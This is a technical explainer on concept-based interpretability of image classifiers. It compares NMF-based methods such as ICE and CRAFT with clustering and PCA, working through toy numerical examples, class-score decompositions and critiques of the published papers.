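Samples in which a concept appears nearly alone can be enough to make the factorization unique. One of their examples has three concepts and six samples, and each sample contains one concept with weight 1 and a second with a smaller weight. The six channels follow the same pattern. The factorization was unique when the smaller weight was 0.1 or 0.3, but not when it was 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.3, the second concept makes up almost a quarter of every sample, and the matrix A contains no zeros. Donoho and Stodden had argued that unique answers require zeros in the data, but their argument used as many concepts as channels, and this example has half as many concepts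 as channels.

This may explain why dividing images into pieces helps. Nearly all of the basketball images contained a jersey, so if whole images were the samples, the jersey would be like the swimmer's torso. A crop or a single grid position may contain the jersey and little else. Global average pooling, by contrast, leaves fewer zeros to restrict the answer, because a pooled channel is zero only if it was zero at every position.

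Assuming separability also makes the problem much easier to solve, and Arora and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for this case. In the second toy data set, the first channel has the values 2 and 1 across the two crops, the second has 1 and 2, and the third has 3 and 3. The third is the sum of the other two, so the first two must each belong to a single concept. Their values give the amounts of wheel and road in each crop, and the dictionary is v1 and v2.

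One could equally assume that each concept has a sample containing only that concept. Applying the same reasoning to samples instead of channels then gives the two crops as the concepts. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they give different answers for the same activations. The plain NMF objective includes neither, so the solver returns whichever exact factorization it reaches first. Lee and Seung note that their updates leave a perfect reconstruction unchanged.

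Laurberg and colleagues proved that if the factorization of the noise-free data is unique, sufficiently small errors in the data cause only small errors in the recovered factors, provided the solver finds the best fit. They tested this on images made by adding together pictures of a man, a dog and the sun in every combination. They ran Lee and Seung's algorithm from 100 starting points and kept the best result. The recovered pictures degraded only slowly as random noise increased.

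Real data depart from the model in ways other than random noise. Laurberg and colleagues also tested errors that occur when one object covers another, so that their pixel values don't add up. Activations have a similar problem. The encoder is not linear, so its response to a wheel on a road may not be the sum of its responses to the wheel and the road. The theorem covers such departures only when they are small, and it gives no threshold for a particular network. On image classifiers, Fel and colleagues found NMF's concepts more stable across subsets of the images than PCA's but less stable than k-means centres.

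### Clustering as a restricted factorization

*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) showed that k-means fits the same scheme. Each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the columns of V are the cluster centres. ReLU activations are non-negative, so their averages are too, and k-means on these activations is NMF with an extra restriction on U. The best NMF therefore never has a larger error than the best k-means result with the same number of concepts. In the first toy example, with two concepts, the error was 0 for NMF and 4 for k-means.

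Requiring the columns of U to be orthogonal leads to the same restriction. Ding, He and colleagues (2005) emphasised this condition in *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means — Spectral Clustering*. Because U has no negative entries, two of its columns can be orthogonal only if no sample has a positive entry in both. Each sample then contains at most one concept, and fixing that concept's coefficient at 1 gives k-means.

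In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues place this condition on the dictionary V instead. There it would prevent two concepts from sharing a channel, which excludes v1 and v2 because both use the third channel, but it would still allow a sample to contain several concepts.

Semi-NMF relaxes the constraints in the other direction. Ding, Li and Jordan start from k-means and allow the coefficients to take any non-negative values, with no restriction on the signs in V. Semi-NMF can therefore handle negative activations, which often occur in layers without a ReLU, and researchers have applied it to language models for this reason. Its concepts still combine only by addition, but a concept can lower some channels as well as raise others.

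The extra freedom lets semi-NMF fit the data at least as well as NMF, but the answer in the first toy example is no longer unique. The vectors (3, −1, 2) and (−1, 3, 2) also fit its three crops exactly. The wheel crop is 0.75 of the first vector plus 0.25 of the second, the road crop is 0.25 of the first plus 0.75 of the second, and the mixed crop is the sum of the two vectors. Donoho and Stodden point out that if only the coefficients have to be non-negative, one can always replace the concept vectors with a set that spreads wider and still encloses the samples. An analyst who wants a unique answer from semi-NMF therefore needs another criterion, such as a preference for sparse vectors.

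### Choosing the rank

The user has to choose the number of concepts, which is the rank of the factorization. With a perfect solver, increasing the rank never increases the error, so choosing the rank with the lowest error would favour more concepts. Lee and Seung suggested keeping the rank low enough that U and V together have fewer entries than A. For 1,000 crops and 2,048 channels, this allows up to 671 concepts, far more than anyone would want to look through.

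Even without noise, the rank of A isn't a reliable way to choose the number of concepts either. Laurberg and colleagues discuss a matrix with the rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Its rank is 3, because the first and last rows have the same sum as the middle two. An SVD therefore needs only three vectors, but an exact NMF needs four concepts. The entries for channel 1 in the first row, channel 3 in the second, channel 2 in the third and channel 4 in the fourth each need a separate concept. A concept that contributed to any two of them would also add activation where one of the two rows has a zero. Vavasis notes that finding the smallest number of concepts for an exact NMF is NP-hard.

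In the first toy example, rank 1 is too low and blends the concepts. The best vector is (1, 1, 2), a mixture of wheel and road, and the error is 4. Rank 2 gives the right concepts and no error. Rank 3 also gives no error, but the answer is no longer unique. NMF could return v1, v2 and almost any third vector, or the three crops themselves. Real activations rarely have a rank at which the error drops to 0, so the analyst has to weigh a better fit against a longer list of concepts, some of which may be near-duplicates.

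Changing the rank of an NMF can also change every concept. When the rank rises from 1 to 2, the SVD keeps its existing vector, (1, 1, 2), and adds (1, −1, 0), as it keeps existing vectors at any higher rank. NMF instead replaces (1, 1, 2) with (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). An analyst who asks for one more concept may therefore have to interpret the whole list again.

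## ICE: factorizing every position of the feature map

Two teams applied NMF to the feature maps of image classifiers in 2018, before ICE. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wanted to show people what one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet had detected in an image. A layer can have hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of activations, which is too many to display. So they flattened the feature map of a single image into a matrix, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and used NMF to reduce it to a few groups.

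These groups describe only the image they came from, and Olah and colleagues warned against reusing them for other images. They also noted that factorizing the activations gives priority to what the network detected, while factorizing the gradients gives priority to what would change its output. They chose the activations, as ICE later did, so a group's effect on the class score had to be calculated separately.

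Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, stacked the rows from many images into one matrix, so that the same concept vectors describe every image. They applied this to photos of a gymnast, using the last convolutional layer of the classifier VGG-19. With one concept, the factorization highlighted most of her body. With two, it separated her midsection from her limbs, with three, it also separated her arms from her legs, and with four, it also picked out the beam. The method needed few images, and one set had only five.

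To check the concepts, Collins and colleagues compared the regions where each was strong with object parts that people had outlined. They scored each match by dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. Cows' heads scored 41%, close to the 42% of a method that had learned from labelled parts, but horses' heads scored 29% against that method's 47%. These scores measure how well the concepts match parts that people name. The method doesn't connect concepts to class scores, so it can't show which ones the classifier depends on. ICE uses the same stacked matrix and adds that connection.

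### One dictionary for all positions

In *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors*, an early version of the ICE paper, Zhang, Miller and colleagues (2020) justify treating each position as a separate sample. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so the vectors at two positions result from the same processing of different regions of the image. The region that can influence a position is its receptive field, and neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields.

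ICE passes n images through the encoder E, which gives each image a grid of h by w positions with c channels. It flattens these grids into a matrix A with n × h × w rows and c columns, and NMF then finds the coefficients U and the dictionary V. With 50 images, ResNet-50's last convolutional stage gives 2,450 rows of 2,048 values, so each concept vector has 2,048 entries, one per channel. For those 50 images, ICE runs the encoder 50 times, whereas ACE may have to run it 7,250 times, once for every enlarged segment. ICE needs no grey fill because the network receives the whole photo.

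The images usually come from one class, and Zhang and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each class in most of their experiments. The images can also come from several classes. To explain a photo of a dog and a cat, the team learned one dictionary from images of both classes, which helps explain why the network chose one class over the other.

For a new image, ICE keeps the dictionary fixed and solves only for the coefficients. Each concept therefore has the same vector in every image, so images can be compared by their concepts, which the groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* don't allow. But the dictionary may have no concept for something in the new image. Take the vectors for wheel, (1, 0, 1), and road, (0, 1, 1), from the earlier examples, and suppose a position in the new image has activations (4, 0, 0). The best coefficients are 2 for wheel and 0 for road, which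 leaves a residual of (2, 0, −2). ICE therefore labels the position as wheel, even though the third channel, which every wheel in the training images activated, is zero.

### Heatmaps and prototype images

The coefficients already form a heatmap, because U has one row for each position. An image's 49 values for one concept, arranged in their 7 by 7 grid, show where that concept is strong. You can overlay the grid on the photo after enlarging it to the size of the input. *Deep Feature Factorization* enlarges it by interpolation, which makes the map look smoother than it is. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the photo. Collins and colleagues had a concept whose heatmap consistently marked the wheels of aeroplanes but overlapped poorly with their outlines, because it was too coarse.

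The same procedure works at other layers. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) scales such maps from any layer to the input's size and replaces negative activations with zero before applying NMF. These heatmaps show the positions where a concept's coefficient is high, but the pixels responsible may lie elsewhere in the receptive field.

ICE shows what a concept looks like by displaying prototypes, the images in which the concept is strongest. To find them, it averages the concept's coefficients over all positions of each image and picks the images with the highest averages. It then rescales each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and highlights the areas above 0.5.

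Averaging favours concepts that cover a large area. Suppose that, on a grid of four positions, a concept has the coefficients 0, 0, 0, 8 in one image and 3, 3, 3, 4 in another. The averages are 2 and 3.25, so ICE ranks the second image higher, although the concept's peak is twice as strong in the first. If the rescaling uses each image's own minimum and maximum, both heatmaps become 0, 0, 0, 1, and ICE highlights only the last position in each. Someone trying to name the concept from the second heatmap would miss the other three positions, where the concept is almost as strong.

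### Splitting a class score exactly

Just before ResNet-50's pooling step, where the head H is linear, the class score splits exactly into a part for each concept, a part for the residual and the bias. (This applies to the score before the softmax, the step that turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues remove that step.)

At every position of an image, the activations equal the sum of the concept vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus the residual. The same is true of the averages. Let v(j) be the vector of concept j, ū(j) the average of its coefficients over the image, and r̄ the average residual:

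average activations = ū(1) v(1) + … + ū(k) v(k) + r̄

The final layer takes the dot product of these averages with the class's weights w and adds the bias b:

class score = ū(1) (w · v(1)) + … + ū(k) (w · v(k)) + w · r̄ + b

The concept's weight, w · v(j), is the same for every image. Multiplying it by ū(j), the amount of the concept in an image, gives the concept's contribution to that image's score.

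Suppose an image has four positions with activations (2, 0, 2), (0, 2, 2), (2, 2, 4) and (4, 0, 0). The head again computes the score as twice the first channel minus the second, now with a bias of 1.

| Part | Average amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Road, (0, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | – | 1 |
| Bias | – | – | 1 |
| Class score | | | 4 |

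The average activations are (2, 1, 2), so the head computes 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, as it should. Without the residual, the explanation would account for only 3 of the 4 points. The missing point comes entirely from the position with activations (4, 0, 0), which the dictionary describes badly.

Because averaging is linear, each concept's contribution to the score can also be split by position. Multiplying the concept's heatmap by its weight and dividing by the number of positions gives each position's share. The first, third and fourth positions each contribute 1 of the wheel's 3 points. At this layer, the heatmap therefore shows both where the concept is and how much each position contributes.

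However, the formula holds for any dictionary, even a random one, because the residual contains whatever the concepts miss. An exact split is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good. Zhang and colleagues tested the quality of the concepts separately. They found that NMF preserved the network's predictions nearly as well as PCA, and that people matched NMF concepts to images more accurately than PCA concepts.

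The weights also depend on the length of the concept vectors. Doubling the wheel vector halves its coefficients and doubles its weight from 2 to 4, while its contribution stays at 3. Contributions can still be compared, but a ranking by weight means little unless the vectors have a common scale. Zhang and colleagues used such a ranking to choose which concepts to show people.

### Why the split fails at earlier layers

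At earlier layers the head isn't linear and a concept has no single weight, so ICE estimates one from the training images. It adds a small multiple of the concept vector to every position of an image's feature map, subtracts the same amount in a second copy, and divides the difference between the two class scores by the size of the change. ICE averages this result over all training images to get the concept's weight.

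Suppose there is only one concept, and the head subtracts 3 from its average amount and replaces a negative result with zero. An image with an amount of 2 scores 0, and a small change in the amount has no effect, so its weight is 0. An image with an amount of 5 scores 2, and the score rises by 1 for each additional unit, so its weight is 1. The average weight is 0.5. Multiplying it by the amounts gives contributions of 1 and 2.5, which don't match the scores of 0 and 2. The average weight describes the class as a whole and can mislead someone who wants to explain one photo.

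Zhang and colleagues give two further reasons for preferring the last layer: its concepts are the most abstract, and it needs the fewest of them to reach a given reconstruction accuracy. An analyst interested in textures may still need an earlier layer, and would then have to accept an approximate split.

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, argued that linear weights like ICE's can be hard to interpret and don't show how features interact. They kept ICE's concepts but used them to train a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of if-then rules. A tree may be easier to follow, but it is a second model that approximates the network. At the last layer, ICE's weights come from the network's own final layer, so using a tree instead loses the exact split of the network's output that those weights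 provide.

### Does ICE treat grass at the top and bottom as different concepts?

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues criticize ICE for finding "localized concepts". They write that because ICE operates at the level of convolutional kernels, it treats grass at the bottom of an image as distinct from grass at the top. They report no experiment and cite no source for this claim.

ICE's formula doesn't make that distinction. Each row of A contains channel values but no coordinates, and all rows share one dictionary. Collins and colleagues call such a matrix a "bag of features" because shuffling its rows doesn't change the result of the factorization. If grass has the activations (0, 3, 0) at both the top and the bottom, the two rows are identical, so the same coefficients are best for both.

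The criticism applies better to concept vectors with separate entries for each position, like those of Kim and colleagues. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) treated a layer's whole output as one vector and made example sets with the stripes always on the same side of the picture. They found that the resulting vector can represent, for instance, stripes on the right instead of stripes in general. *Probing the Probes* (2025) prevents this by training on channel values pooled over all positions, which leaves one entry per channel, as in ICE.

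But the encoder may give the same grass different activations at different positions, and NMF could then separate them. The likely cause is zero padding, the border of zeros that most convolutional layers add around their input to keep the grid the same size. Suppose one channel has the value 3 wherever there is grass, and a second subtracts from each pixel the one above it. In a uniform patch of grass with pixel value 1, the second channel is 0, except in the top row of the image, where it is 1 − 0 = 1. Grass therefore has the activations (3, 1) in the top row and (3, 0) elsewhere. NMF with two concepts can fit these activations perfectly with (3, 1) for grass in the top row and (3, 0) for the rest, or equally well with (3, 0) for all grass and (0, 1) for the border.

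Real networks do carry position information. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) used a small network without padding to predict position. The network could not do so on its own, but it could from the features of a pretrained classifier. Adding a border of zeros to the small network itself improved its predictions, and doubling the border's width improved them further. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) showed that position can survive even global average pooling, because different channels encode different locations. This matters for ICE because its dictionary consists of channel values. However, the networks in that experiment had to output the location, so the result does not show how much position information an ordinary classifier retains.

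The concepts in *Deep Feature Factorization* give more direct evidence, since the method builds its matrix as ICE does. One concept followed the gymnast's legs through several poses, which would be unlikely if concepts were tied to fixed positions. For motorbikes, however, two of three concepts divided the wheel into its top and bottom halves. This resembles the split that Fel and colleagues describe, but it is within the object, and the bottom of a wheel also looks different because it touches the road. Their own example is ambiguous in the same way. Grass at the top of a photo is often farther away, with a finer texture and different surroundings, so a network could represent it differently without encoding its position.

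So the criticism is wrong about how ICE works, but the results it predicts are possible, though unproven. One could test the prediction by pasting the same patch of grass near the top and near the bottom of a plain background, then comparing ICE's coefficients at the two places, using a dictionary learned from ordinary photos. If the coefficients differ, repeating the comparison at various distances from the border would show whether padding is the cause.

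## CRAFT: factorizing image crops, layer by layer

CRAFT uses the same factorization as ICE, but each row of A describes a crop of an image instead of one position in a feature map. Like ACE, it cuts up the images before encoding them. Fel and colleagues also added ways to split a concept into sub-concepts and to trace a concept back to pixels, and an importance score based on how much the output varies when the concepts are randomly scaled down.

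### Choosing the images and cutting the crops

To explain a class, Fel and colleagues collect the images that the network assigns to it, whatever their labels. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of shovels. The network recognises 80 of them and also classifies 15 photos of other things as shovels. CRAFT works with all 95 images, so whatever caused the 15 mistakes can turn up as a concept. Using only the 80 correct ones could hide a bias, and the aim is to understand the model rather than how people labelled the data. The set excludes the 20 shovels that the network missed, so the concepts can't show why it missed them.

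Users of the published code make this choice themselves. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) ask in the code's instructions only for a set of images from the class. Someone who loads a folder of images labelled as shovels will include the 20 misses and leave out the 15 mistakes.

CRAFT then takes random rectangular crops and enlarges each to the network's full input size. Xplique, the software library that includes CRAFT, uses crops of 64 by 64 pixels by default. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, each crop covers about 8% of the area and is enlarged 3.5 times in width and height. Many networks train on crops, but a given network's training may not have included crops this tight.

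CRAFT crops images without regard to object edges, so a crop of a wheel will often include some road. NMF can represent such a crop as a mixture of concepts, so CRAFT doesn't need a segmentation algorithm. But it uses a single crop size, while ACE segments each image at three resolutions. A wheel 150 pixels wide doesn't fit in a 64-pixel crop, so CRAFT may return spokes and tyre edges as separate concepts.

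Fel and colleagues compared CRAFT's concepts with ACE's for three ImageNet classes. For "church", CRAFT found vaults, crosses and stained glass, and for "English springer", a dog breed, it found eyes, noses and fluffy ears. They considered these concepts distinct and thought ACE's examples showed the bias that its grey fill can introduce. The comparison was only visual. Each method also used its own importance score to choose which concepts to display, so some of the difference may come from the ranking rather than the crops.

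### Averaging a crop into a single row

The encoder turns each enlarged crop into a feature map, and global average pooling reduces the map to one vector, which becomes a row of A. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments, so for a layer with 2,048 channels, the dictionary V has 2,048 rows and 25 columns.

Pooling can mix concepts that ICE would keep apart. In the earlier examples, the vector for wheel was (1, 0, 1) and the vector for road was (0, 1, 1). If a crop's feature map has just two positions, with activations (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), ICE would use them as two rows, one pure wheel and one pure road. CRAFT would average them into the single row (1, 1, 2), which contains one unit of each concept.

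If every crop had wheel and road in equal parts, all the rows would be multiples of (1, 1, 2). A single concept, "wheel on road", would fit them perfectly, and the data would provide no basis for splitting it in two. ICE's two rows, by contrast, determine both vectors.

Smaller crops reduce the mixing. Cutting this crop in half gives one crop of the wheel and one of the road. If enlarging them leaves the activations roughly unchanged, their rows are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), the same as ICE's. But a crop can be too small. A 16-pixel crop of a tyre, enlarged 14 times, may be only a black square.

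Cropping has two advantages over using positions of the feature map. First, the encoder processes each crop as a whole image, so zero padding surrounds all crops in the same way. In ICE, the padding might cause grass at the top of a photo to be separated from grass at the bottom. Second, a row in CRAFT depends only on the pixels inside the crop, whereas the activations at a position in ICE may also reflect neighbouring objects within its receptive field.

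For a new image, CRAFT only has to solve for the coefficients, which is a non-negative least squares problem:

minimise ½ ‖a − V u‖² subject to u ≥ 0

Here a is the image's pooled activations and u is its list of concept coefficients. The image can be a whole photo, but this assumes that a dictionary learned from enlarged crops also suits photos where the wheel is 3.5 times smaller and has a street around it. A large residual would suggest that the dictionary doesn't suit them.

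### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

ACE and ICE both require the user to choose a layer. Fel and colleagues regard this as one of their most obvious weaknesses, because different concepts can merge at different depths of the network. A classifier's final layer is linear, so the layers before it have to make the classes linearly separable. Researchers commonly assume that these layers do so by drawing the activations of each class closer together, which is called neural collapse. Two visual features of the same class may then have distinct activations halfway through the network and almost identical ones near the end.

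Suppose crops of a parachute's canopy and crops of its cords both have the activations (4, 0) at a late layer, where the first channel responds to anything that suggests a parachute. No factorization at that layer can separate them. At an earlier layer, the canopy crops have the activations (5, 1, 0) and the cord crops have (0, 1, 5). NMF with two concepts recovers both vectors there, because the zeros in the first and third channels rule out any concept vector that mixes the two.

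CRAFT's recursion works in this way:

1. Factorize the crops at a late layer and look at the concepts.
2. For a concept that is hard to understand, keep the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it.
3. Pass these crops through a shorter encoder, which stops at an earlier layer, and pool the activations.
4. Factorize the result. The new concept vectors are the sub-concepts.

With 5,000 crops, the second factorization uses 500. An analyst can repeat the procedure at still earlier layers to build a hierarchy. Fel and colleagues point out that the first factorization is already such a step, since it takes images grouped by the class score and splits them at a layer before the output. In their example from the ImageNet class "parachute", a concept that is incoherent at one layer splits into sub-concepts at an earlier one. In their tests with people, sub-concepts were somewhat more coherent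 than the concepts they came from.

The merging can't be complete, at least for crops. For "chain saw", CRAFT found six concepts, which seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. NMF could not have found them if all crops of the class had nearly the same activations. So recursion is a remedy for particular concepts, and a person still has to decide which ones need it.

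The second factorization describes everything in the selected crops, not only the part that the concept accounted for. If most wheel crops include some road, it may return road as a "sub-concept" of wheel. The 10% share is also fixed, so if a concept is strong in only 2% of the crops, most of the selected crops could be weak examples. ACE's fixed limit of 40 segments has the same problem.

A parent concept's vector also isn't a sum of its sub-concepts' vectors, because it belongs to a different layer with different channels. So one can't say that a concept is, for instance, 60% canopy and 40% cords. The hierarchy connects groups of crops that people can look at, but doesn't show how the network combines the sub-concepts.

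### Tracing a concept back to the pixels

Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes CRAFT as a move from *where* a network looks to *what* it perceives. A user may well want both, but pooling has removed the positions. CRAFT recovers them with concept attribution maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that affect a single concept's coefficient. Many heatmap methods need a gradient, here the rate at which the coefficient changes with each pixel. This gradient is difficult to compute because the coefficient comes from an optimisation problem instead of a formula.

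The pseudo-inverse of the dictionary gives the least-squares coefficients in a single matrix multiplication, but it doesn't keep them from being negative. For an image with activations (4, 0, 1), it gives 3 units of the wheel vector and −1 unit of the road vector, while non-negative least squares gives 2.5 units of wheel and no road. Fel and colleagues reject the pseudo-inverse because it solves the unconstrained problem that leads to the SVD.

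They start instead from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained problem like this one. Each concept j gets an extra number λ(j), called a multiplier, and the conditions are

Vᵀ (V u − a) − λ = 0

u(j) ≥ 0, λ(j) ≥ 0 and λ(j) u(j) = 0 for every concept j

In the first line, the slope of the error with respect to each coefficient equals that coefficient's multiplier. The product condition means that at least one of the two must be 0. If a concept's coefficient is positive, its multiplier is 0, so the error is flat and a small change in the coefficient wouldn't reduce it. If the multiplier is positive, the coefficient is 0, and raising it would increase the error. In the example, the multipliers are 0 for wheel and 1.5 for road.

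Now suppose the activations change slightly. The coefficients and multipliers must change too, so that the conditions still hold. The implicit function theorem turns this requirement into a derivative. Let F be the left-hand sides of the two equations, Vᵀ (V u − a) − λ and the products λ(j) u(j), so that F = 0 at the solution. Then

∂(u, λ)/∂a = −(∂F/∂(u, λ))⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

The first equation, for the wheel, is 2 u(1) + u(2) − a(1) − a(3) − λ(1) = 0. The road coefficient u(2) and the multiplier λ(1) both stay at 0 under a small change, so u(1) rises by half of any increase in a(1) or a(3). Raising the first channel from 4 to 4.2 therefore raises the wheel coefficient from 2.5 to 2.6 and leaves the road coefficient at 0. The pseudo-inverse would have raised the wheel coefficient by 0.13 and moved the road coefficient further below zero.

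The last step is the ordinary chain rule:

∂u/∂x = ∂u/∂a · ∂a/∂x

Ordinary backpropagation through the encoder provides the second factor. If brightening a pixel by one unit raises the first channel by 0.4 and the third by 0.2, it raises the wheel coefficient by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Repeating this for every pixel gives the gradient for the wheel concept. CRAFT does one backward pass for each of the 25 concepts, which takes far less computation than a separate pass for each of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

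This approach needs the solution and the multipliers, but not the steps the solver took to reach them. The popular NMF program in scikit-learn, a Python library, doesn't return the multipliers, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver, which starts from scikit-learn's solution. Inverting the matrix would take too much computation, so they solve the corresponding linear system iteratively.

The derivative doesn't exist everywhere. For the activations (2, 0, 2), the road has both a coefficient and a multiplier of 0. If the second channel rises, the road's coefficient rises immediately, but if the first channel rises, it stays at 0, so no single slope describes both changes. If the dictionary can also vary, as it does in the paper's general formula, the scale of each concept vector is arbitrary, so the solution isn't isolated and the matrix in the formula has no inverse. The maps avoid the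 problem with scale because they keep the dictionary fixed.

With the gradient available, an analyst can use any gradient-based heatmap method on a concept instead of a class. For "chain saw", Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a feature map by their gradients and adds them up. Methods that only need the network's output work too. For example, an analyst can cover a patch of the image, solve for the coefficients again and record how far the wheel coefficient drops. Fel and colleagues object to gradient-based importance scores because the gradients of neural networks are noisy. The same objection applies to gradient-based heatmaps, which is a reason to cover patches instead when the extra computation is practical.

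ICE doesn't need any of this, because its coefficients already form a heatmap. An analyst could get a similar heatmap from CRAFT's dictionary by solving for the coefficients at every position of a photo's feature map. In the Xplique documentation, Fel and colleagues strongly recommend splitting the network before the pooling layer, which keeps the feature map available. Gradients with respect to pixels can give a finer map than ICE's 7 by 7 grid, but Grad-CAM is limited to the resolution of the feature map it uses.

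By default, Xplique displays only the parts of a concept's heatmap above its 90th percentile, so about a tenth of the map usually stands out, whether the concept is strong in the image or barely present. The concept's coefficient is a better guide to its strength.

### The astronaut and the shovel

Fel and colleagues open the paper with a photo of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classifies as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap doesn't explain why an astronaut's body or the lunar surface would lead to that label.

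To apply CRAFT, one collects images that the network classifies as shovels, factorizes their crops, and looks at the crops with the highest coefficients for each concept. Solving for the astronaut photo's coefficients shows which of these concepts are present, and the importance score ranks them. The two most influential were "dirt", which is common in photos of shovels, and "ski pants". The maps show where each concept appears in the photo.

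Fel and colleagues suggest that people often wear ski pants to clear snow from their driveways, so the network learned to associate the pants with shovels. The training images probably included no astronauts' trousers, and the network treated them as ski pants. This explains the mistake in a way the heatmap can't, and it points to a bias in the training data that an engineer could try to correct.

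Another possible reading is that the dictionary lacks a concept for something in the new image, as can also happen with ICE. A dictionary learned from shovel images is unlikely to have a concept for spacesuits. Suppose the ski-pants vector is (3, 0, 1) and the suit's activations are (3, 4, 1). The best coefficient is exactly 1, so the suit looks like a perfect example of ski pants, but the residual is (0, 4, 0). If the head computes the shovel score by adding the first two channels, ski pants account for 3 of the 7 points, and the other 4 come from something not in the dictionary.

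So the name "ski pants" could mean that the network represents the two garments similarly, or only that the list had no better concept. The size of the residual would help distinguish these explanations. A more direct test would be to edit the photo, for example by replacing the suit's trousers or the ground, and measure how much the shovel score falls. Fel and colleagues present the astronaut as an illustration, not as a test of this kind.

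### No unique answer, scarce images and concepts without names

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorization may not be unique. They were reassured to find little variation between runs, but they stress that there is no formal guarantee and suggest that favoring sparse factors might help. The experiments they cite measured how the class score changes as concepts are removed or restored. Two different dictionaries could give similar score curves, so consistent curves don't prove that CRAFT finds the same concepts each time.

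Comparing the concepts themselves is a more direct check. *Cluster Paths* (2025) applied CRAFT to a network that classifies hair colour, running it with two random seeds for every combination of crop size and number of concepts it tried. To measure stability, it paired each concept from one run with a concept from the other and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. Three further measures were higher for settings in which a few concepts had most of the importance and the concepts didn't duplicate each other. It then chose the setting with the best overall balance. However, it rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the settings tried, so a stability of 1 means only that no other setting was more stable.

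CRAFT also needs many images of the class, so it is less suitable where data are scarce. Fel and colleagues recommend at least 500, ten times as many as ACE used per class. But an example in the Xplique documentation uses only 50. The number of concepts also varies, from 25 in the paper to a default of 20 in the library and 10 in the example code. A user who follows the examples may therefore get a rather different list of concepts than the paper's procedure would give.

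The remaining limit is that a concept's crops may have no clear label, and Fel and colleagues warn that choosing one can introduce confirmation bias. They suggest using image captioning to describe the crops. They also generate a synthetic image for each concept by adjusting its pixels until its activations are both strong and closely aligned with the concept vector. They judged that the images for "chain saw", "English springer" and "golf ball" reflected the concepts. Fel later developed a new way to make such images and included it in an interactive display of the main concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

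The concepts can be ambiguous, as they were for the hair-colour network. For the class "blond", the six most important concepts in *Cluster Paths* were hair highlights, warm orange hues, dark backgrounds, yellow hues, pink hues and black backgrounds. Only the first is clearly about hair, and the dark and black backgrounds look like near-duplicates. For "bald", one concept was related to the shape of the temples, and the other five were colours or backgrounds.

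*Cluster Paths* concludes that lighting is a powerful cue for this network. Its method, which groups images by the clusters they fall into at successive layers, gives some support for this. One group of images that the network classified as blond had mostly warm, earthy backgrounds and included several people with brown hair. But colour also varies a lot between photos, and a factorization may pick it up for that reason alone. Fel and colleagues got mainly colour-based concepts even from a network with random weights. Changing the backgrounds without changing the hair would show whether the hair-colour network depends on them.

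## What clustering, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders recover from the same activations

ACE, ICE and CRAFT cut up images differently and also factorize the activations differently, so comparing their finished concepts can't show which of the two is responsible for a result. In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues set the cutting aside and compare only the factorizations. They treat each one as a search for the coefficients U and the dictionary V that

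minimise ‖A − U Vᵀ‖²

under a different restriction. Besides k-means and NMF, the framework covers PCA, which Zhang and colleagues had tested against NMF for ICE, and the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns both a dictionary and a way of computing the coefficients.

| Method | Restriction | What a concept vector is |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | The centre of a dense group of samples |
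| PCA | The columns of V have length 1 and are perpendicular | A direction in which the samples vary |
| NMF | U and V have no negative entries | A part that adds to other parts |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained network computes U from A, and each row of U has few non-zero entries | A learned feature, of which each sample uses only a few |

K-means replaces each sample with an average of real activations, so its reconstructions stay close to what the layer produces. But it can't represent a sample as a mixture of concepts, which is why the crop of a wheel on a road needed its own cluster centre in the earlier example.

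PCA has the loosest restriction, and no other dictionary of the same size reconstructs the activations more closely. However, its vectors must be perpendicular, and concepts needn't be. The vectors for wheel, (1, 0, 1), and road, (0, 1, 1), share the third channel, so PCA can't return both. Fel and colleagues suspect that perpendicular vectors are a poor fit for a single class at a late layer, where the network has drawn that class's activations together. NMF allows concepts to share channels, which suits a network whose neurons each contribute to several concepts.

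PCA's reconstructions can also contain negative values, which a ReLU layer never outputs. Suppose three samples have the activations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). With one component, PCA describes each sample as the average, (1.67, 1.67), plus a multiple of (1, −1). Its closest approximation to (4, 0) is (3.67, −0.33). If an analyst passes this to the head H, the resulting class score is weak evidence of how the network treats real images.

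### What PCA misses

A part that is equally strong in every image doesn't vary, so PCA has no component for it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA might not identify as important for a class of dogs if every image shows one. Jerseys in basketball photos are a similar case.

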